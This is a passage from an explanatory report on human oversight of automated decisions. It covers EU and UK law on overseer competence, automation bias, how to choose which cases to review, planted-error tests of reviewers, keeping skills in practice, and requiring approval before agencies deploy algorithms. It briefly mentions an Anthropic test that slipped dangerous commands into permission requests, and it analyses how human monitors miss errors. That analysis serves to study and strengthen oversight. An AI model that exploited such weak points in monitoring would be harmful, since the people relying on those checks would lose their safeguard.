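Other choices depend on values, such as whether publicly funded care should let a woman bathe every day or only keep her safe. Practitioners can explain what each option would mean for her, but legislators and courts have better authority to decide, and the people affected should have a say. An AI grader may hide disagreement about such choices. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the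 marking rules were silent, the examiners split between two coherent interpretations, but none of the models reproduced the minority one. The minority was a single examiner, and the sample had only 15 answers. Still, an agency that chose its AI grader by agreement with the majority would build in the majority's interpretation.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that people can trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. That person could be a senior official who no longer assesses anyone, provided she can get advice from people who do and has the power to correct a decision or stop the system.

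### How small can the group of experts become?

In a rough estimate for the agency that once had ten caseworkers, unusual cases and appeals take about 1.5 working years, and an audit with two reviewers per case takes about 1.7. The agency needs about 3.2 caseworkers, or 2.3 if AI halves the audit work. In practice that means three or four, with little time left for training or revising the standard.

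A larger agency could manage with a smaller share of its old staff, because the audit sample hardly grows with the number of decisions. An agency with 440,000 cases a year would also need to audit about 1,825 of them for the same precision. Its staff would still have more appeals and unusual cases to handle, unless AI took over most of those too.

The variety of cases limits the savings more than their number does. Wu and colleagues needed 29 physicians to rate the possible actions in 100 cases because the cases covered ten specialties. A nurse who knows strokes well may be a poor judge of what someone with motor neurone disease will need in three months. Several agencies could share a specialist in a rare illness, but she would have to keep seeing patients with it, because she can't learn from old files how their needs are changing.

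## How can an organisation keep its oversight competent?

If an agency keeps only three or four caseworkers to oversee 44,000 automated decisions a year, competent oversight depends heavily on who they are and how the agency organises their work. Laws regulate who can do the job more closely than how the work is organised.

### What the law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight. In the European Commission's official text, *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely. Suppliers must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

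Neither article specifies what the overseer must be competent in. Article 14 is better read as requiring knowledge of the subject being decided, not just of the system, because its purpose is to prevent risks to health, safety and rights, and nobody can prevent a risk without recognising it. A benefits clerk who has taken the supplier's course, for example, could still have no idea how a disabled applicant will manage on 20 hours of care. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adds that a regulator can see whether an organisation has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could correct a bad output.

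These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (amended *Article 113*) for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment and critical infrastructure. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules people have written, so the two duties probably would not cover a formula like the one in Arkansas.

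The GDPR already covers automated decisions, with or without AI. Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects if no person takes part in them. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Article 22 therefore still applies to a credit agency when a bank clerk signs off on each decision but simply follows the score.

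The court did not decide what the clerk would have to know. European data protection authorities want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's authority, the AEPD, also considers the reviewer's capacity, diligence and independence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with a test of whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". Under the British regulator's guidance, the reviewer should similarly have the authority and competence to overrule the system. None of these standards clearly requires a nurse to review care awards, though a reviewer who knows nothing about care would be very unlikely to meet them.

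In North America, the general rules focus on knowledge of the software. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI so that they can interpret its output and act on it. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision when the impact is high, and it requires training in how the system works. An official could complete this training without learning anything about the people whose cases she decides.

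Since January 2025, California has allowed health insurers to refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, makes the decision. That person must consider the patient's history and circumstances. But the rule doesn't set a minimum time for each case, and a qualified person can still be a poor check. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

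### Which cases, and how long for each?

An agency can get better results from the same overseer by changing which cases she reviews. In the earlier example, an overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5% reviewed all 10,000 decisions and raised the number of errors from 500 to 675. Suppose she instead reviews only the 1,000 decisions that the software rates as least certain, and these contain 250 of the errors. She fixes 150 errors and introduces about 38, so the total falls from 500 to about 388.

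This works only if the software's confidence levels are a good guide to its mistakes. EDPS recommends that systems display their confidence level and pass unclear cases to a person, such as an application in which the declared income conflicts with the records. But in the example, the software reported high confidence in the other 250 wrong decisions, so the overseer never sees them. The agency therefore needs to send her some random cases too. EDPS also warns that reviewing a sample after the decisions have taken effect can be too late for the people concerned.

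The number of decisions the agency chooses to review also affects how long a reviewer can spend on each. The agency makes 200 decisions a day. At ten minutes each, one caseworker can review 45, so reviewing all of them would take more than four people. If one reviewer has to sign every award, she gets just over two minutes for each. The EDPS's 2026 checklist recommends safeguards including a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and rest periods after demanding decisions. Research in aviation suggests that time pressure makes automation bias worse, but it doesn't establish how many minutes are enough for reviewing benefits decisions. The agency could find out by giving reviewers different amounts of time and measuring how many known errors they catch.

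Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops viewed concentrating on borderline cases more positively than checking every answer. Faas and colleagues argue that overseers work better when they feel they contribute something. Selecting cases may therefore motivate overseers as well as save time.

### Deciding before seeing the output

An overseer can form her own view before she sees the software's answer. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), some participants had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than participants who received the advice and an explanation straight away. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that chooses its software by staff satisfaction could end up with a less effective one.

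Recording a first judgement also lets the agency see how far the software influences its staff. If a nurse writes 35 hours, sees the software's 20 and approves 22, the record shows how much she changed her decision after seeing the output. It doesn't show who was right, so the agency also needs a way to settle disagreements. The EDPS recommends a documented procedure that can end with senior management. But a senior manager may know less about strokes than the nurse, so a second nurse who decides without seeing the first nurse's figures or the software's would often be a better judge.

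The EDPS describes two ways for two people to check a decision: one can review the other's decision, or both can decide independently. Deciding independently costs more but prevents the first person's answer from influencing the second. The AI Act requires two competent people to separately check a match from certain biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

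Deciding first takes nearly as long as doing the work without software. If the nurse did this for every award, the agency would save little of her time. The agency could require it only for cases where the software's output is uncertain and a random sample of the rest. The method protects people's independence but does not make them open-minded, as the caseworkers in Douglas County showed.

### The effort of disagreeing

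A UK Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases recommends cases and actions to immigration officials. The Guardian reported in November 2024, citing documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one by clicking a button. The Home Office said that the tool follows fixed rules and that a person remains responsible for each decision.

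Suppose an official must spend five minutes explaining each recommendation she rejects. If she rejects eight of the 40 she reviews in a day, she spends 40 minutes on explanations, while a colleague who accepts every recommendation spends none. A manager who counts finished cases will think the colleague is more productive. DLA Piper warns that in a busy office this imbalance can turn the system's advice into the actual decision.

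An organisation may benefit from making overrides harder. If only 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, most overrides may be mistakes, and an extra step could prevent more bad overrides than good ones. Allegheny County's screeners needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides and still rejected many faulty scores. But the extra step helps only if people doubt an output more strongly when it is wrong. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the measures researchers still have to evaluate.

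A fairer design would require officials to support either choice with one specific fact from the file. An official who accepts the output might write that the claimant's payslips match the tax record. This takes perhaps half a minute and shows whether she opened the file. Officials could still paste the same sentence into every case, so someone has to read a sample of the reasons.

### Power and feedback

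In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. Ofqual's external advisory group may have had all the expertise it needed, but it had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. The government went back to the teachers' grades within days of the A-level results, after public protests.

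The EDPS recommends putting the power to override in the overseer's job description. It also says she should be able to stop the whole system, without reprisal, if she suspects a fault that affects many cases. An override corrects only one award, so it would not have fixed the coding error in Arkansas, which cut the hours of everyone with the same condition. Stopping the system makes people wait for their money, so the agency should decide beforehand which awards it can safely extend in the meantime.

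The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether overseers have real power to override. According to an external audit that the EDPS cites, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. A perfect overseer would also follow 95% of recommendations if the system were right 95% of the time, and so would an officer who changed 5% of cases at random. To tell the two apart, auditors would have to find out which recommendations were wrong.

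Overseers also need to see the results of such checks, including for outputs they accepted. If managers examine only overrides, staff learn that they will face awkward questions only when they override. Feedback should also reach the people who maintain the software, since 30 overrides for the same reason may point to one bad rule.

Evidence suggests that feedback improves performance modestly. A review of 140 trials in health care by Noah Ivers and colleagues (2012) found that showing professionals how they had performed typically raised their compliance with recommended practice by 4.3 percentage points. Feedback worked better when it was repeated, came from a supervisor or colleague, and included a clear target. However, these professionals were not overseeing software, and compliance is easier to measure than good judgement. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops also wanted to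 exchange views with other overseers. A weekly discussion of a few disputed cases would provide both feedback and this exchange at little expense.

### Blame without control

An overseer without enough time, information or power may still get the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, blaming the nearest person protects the technology.

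After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green accepts that the two officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But he thinks the companies and the police chief were more responsible, because they chose to use a system they knew was unreliable.

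In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The driver was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road and braked, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but crash investigators found that it had done too little to make sure she was supervising the car. Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, which is spending hours watching for a rare emergency.

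Blaming the overseer also makes later oversight worse. If an agency punishes a nurse for approving a bad award, her colleagues may start changing sound awards to protect themselves. If it punishes her for a mistaken override, they may approve everything. In both cases the cause of the bad award remains. EDPS therefore recommends a root-cause analysis after each failure. The agency would ask how many awards the nurse had to review that day, what her screen showed and why the software produced the figure. It can still discipline a nurse who ignored a clear duty she was able to carry out.

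### Testing overseers with planted errors

An organisation can measure whether its overseers catch errors by planting some. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Threat Image Projection software adds a realistic picture of a weapon or other threat to an X-ray image at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she spotted it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the method because it keeps people alert and helps them learn from their mistakes. Anthropic ran a similar test by replacing harmless permission requests with dangerous commands.

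People need this practice because they are more likely to miss what they rarely see. In a laboratory search task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a later experiment, short periods with many targets and full feedback reduced misses for some time afterwards. Much of the change came because people became more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms or, in an agency, more overrides of correct decisions.

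Suppose the home care agency plants 200 wrong awards among its reviewers' ordinary cases over several months, and they find 130. Their hit rate is 65%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) = 0.066,

or about 7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 58% and 72%. If four reviewers share the errors equally, each sees only 50, and the margin for one person is about 13 points. The agency can use the result to decide whether the team needs more time or training, but it shouldn't rank the four reviewers by it.

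The result also depends on which errors the agency plants. Suppose half are blatant, such as five hours a week for a woman who can't stand, and half are subtle. Reviewers find 80 of the 100 blatant errors and 50 of the 100 subtle ones, again 130 in total. If 90% of the software's real errors are subtle, reviewers catch only about 53% of all its real errors. Someone who knows the field therefore has to write the planted errors, preferably from mistakes that audits and appeals have uncovered.

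The agency should also include awards that experts have confirmed as correct, because reviewers can achieve a good hit rate simply by changing a great many awards. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 10 of 200 confirmed awards, a false override rate of 5%. If 5% of the software's awards are wrong, a team with a 65% hit rate introduces more errors than it removes once its false override rate exceeds about 3.4%. The team seems to be over this limit, but the margin of error for 10 out of 200 is about three percentage points, so the agency would need to test more confirmed awards to be sure.

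Reviewing all 400 test cases at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, and experts need more time to prepare them. The agency must also remove each test case before it can affect a real person. Staff may see the tests as a trap if they don't know about them, so the agency should tell them that tests take place but not which cases are tests.

Planted errors test only the review, but undercover tests can cover the whole process. In 2015 undercover American investigators got fake weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported, in a test of the scanners, searches and staff together. A benefits agency could similarly have someone pose as an applicant and give an assessor a full account of a fictional life. This would also catch errors that enter through the survey, which a reviewer who sees only the answers would miss.

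### Keeping the skill in use

Research on lost skills suggests that a reviewer who gets good at spotting planted errors may still lose the ability to set an award herself. To prevent this, an agency can give each caseworker a quota of cases to decide without seeing the software's answer. A hundred cases a year at about 22 minutes each take roughly five working days. If every case needs a three-hour home visit, the same hundred cases take 40 days, almost a fifth of the working year.

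The agency can recover part of this cost by choosing the unaided cases at random and also using them in its re-decision audit. It can protect applicants from the caseworker's mistakes by comparing her award with the software's before either takes effect. The closest evidence that working unaided preserves skill is the observational study of Japanese doctors, who regularly worked without AI and kept theirs. Nobody knows how many unaided cases a caseworker needs to stay competent. EDPS recommends regularly testing people's decisions without the system but doesn't set a number.

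In a manual shift, a whole team works without the software for a day. This shows whether the paper forms still exist and whether anyone remembers whom to call. But if four caseworkers can decide only 80 of the day's 200 cases by hand, 120 people wait longer. An agency could limit the delay by switching off the software in one district at a time.

A study of airline pilots provides some evidence that regular manual practice helps. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 pilots in simulators and found that those with more practice flew a manual approach more precisely. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. The groups had different jobs and the study did not assign practice at random, so it can't show how much an occasional manual shift would help. It also measured how well pilots handled the controls, which resembles a caseworker's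 job less than navigation does.

Simulators let people practise emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to arrange. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States must pass an operating test every year. Simulators need equipment, instructors and time away from work, though a benefits agency can build a simple version from closed files with some of the facts changed. David Cook and colleagues (2011) reviewed 609 studies of simulation in health education and found large gains in skill compared with no training. But most of these studies concerned learning a skill, and an agency also needs to know how often experienced staff should return to practise.

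The exercises should vary. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots in a simulator, half of them with unpredictable scenarios. That half then coped better with a new surprise, though the size of the benefit is uncertain with only ten pilots in each group. The result fits Casner and colleagues' suggestion that practising a few familiar faults is not enough. The EDPS also recommends including past system failures in training, and cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias.

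Rotation moves people between tasks. A nurse might review awards for three months and then visit applicants for three, and the visits would teach her about effects of the awards that she can't learn from files. The EDPS recommends rotation to stop people getting too used to one task, but its checklist cites no trials. Handovers take time, and an agency that moves its only specialist in motor neurone disease to other cases may lose more skill than it preserves.

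### Making agencies prove it first

Green thinks training and better design can improve human oversight but doubts that they can fix it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions before adopting it. In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether it should use the algorithm. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithms become. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

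| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide without it |
| The algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

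If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency also has to show that they can. Green suggests testing this in cheap experiments, first with laypeople to find obvious problems, and then with the professionals who will do the work. The agency would keep monitoring those professionals after the launch, because people's use of an algorithm can change. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also calls for continuous testing, and warns that oversight without it could make matters worse for the people affected.

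In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans and respond to comments, as American agencies already do with new regulations. EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before an organisation deploys a system. According to its checklist, a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

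This might have stopped Robodebt, because an honest public report would have had to explain the income averaging, and welfare lawyers could have objected before the first notice went out. But officials who misled the Ombudsman might also have misled the public, so someone independent would need to check the report. Voters may also support a system that is harsh to a small group, so public approval doesn't guarantee a humane one.

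The main objections are cost and delay. If new software would reduce an agency's errors from 2,000 a year to 1,000, each month of waiting for approval means about 83 more wrong decisions. Strict rules for new systems can also protect a worse existing one, because the officials the software would assist have never had to prove that their own judgement works. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways, and he would apply the procedure only where the stakes are high.

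Some of the proof he asks for takes little work to gather. An agency can run the software on current cases while officials still make the real decisions, and have overseers review its outputs without affecting applicants. If all errors count equally, the agency then needs only to check whether more than half of the overseers' overrides are justified. Suppose independent experts re-decide 200 randomly chosen overridden cases and find that 120 of the overrides, or 60%, were right. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the overseers very probably improve on the software. At 45 minutes per case, the experts' review takes 150 hours, about a month's work for one caseworker.

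It takes much more work to show that the software and its overseers together make fewer errors than the present officials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, the agency would need about 6,700 cases in each group. Experts would spend about 10,000 hours deciding them again, which is six years of one caseworker's time. A county with ten caseworkers could not spare that much time, though several counties using the same software could share the work. For Australia's aged care system, which assesses more than 200,000 people a year, it would be a small addition to the workload.
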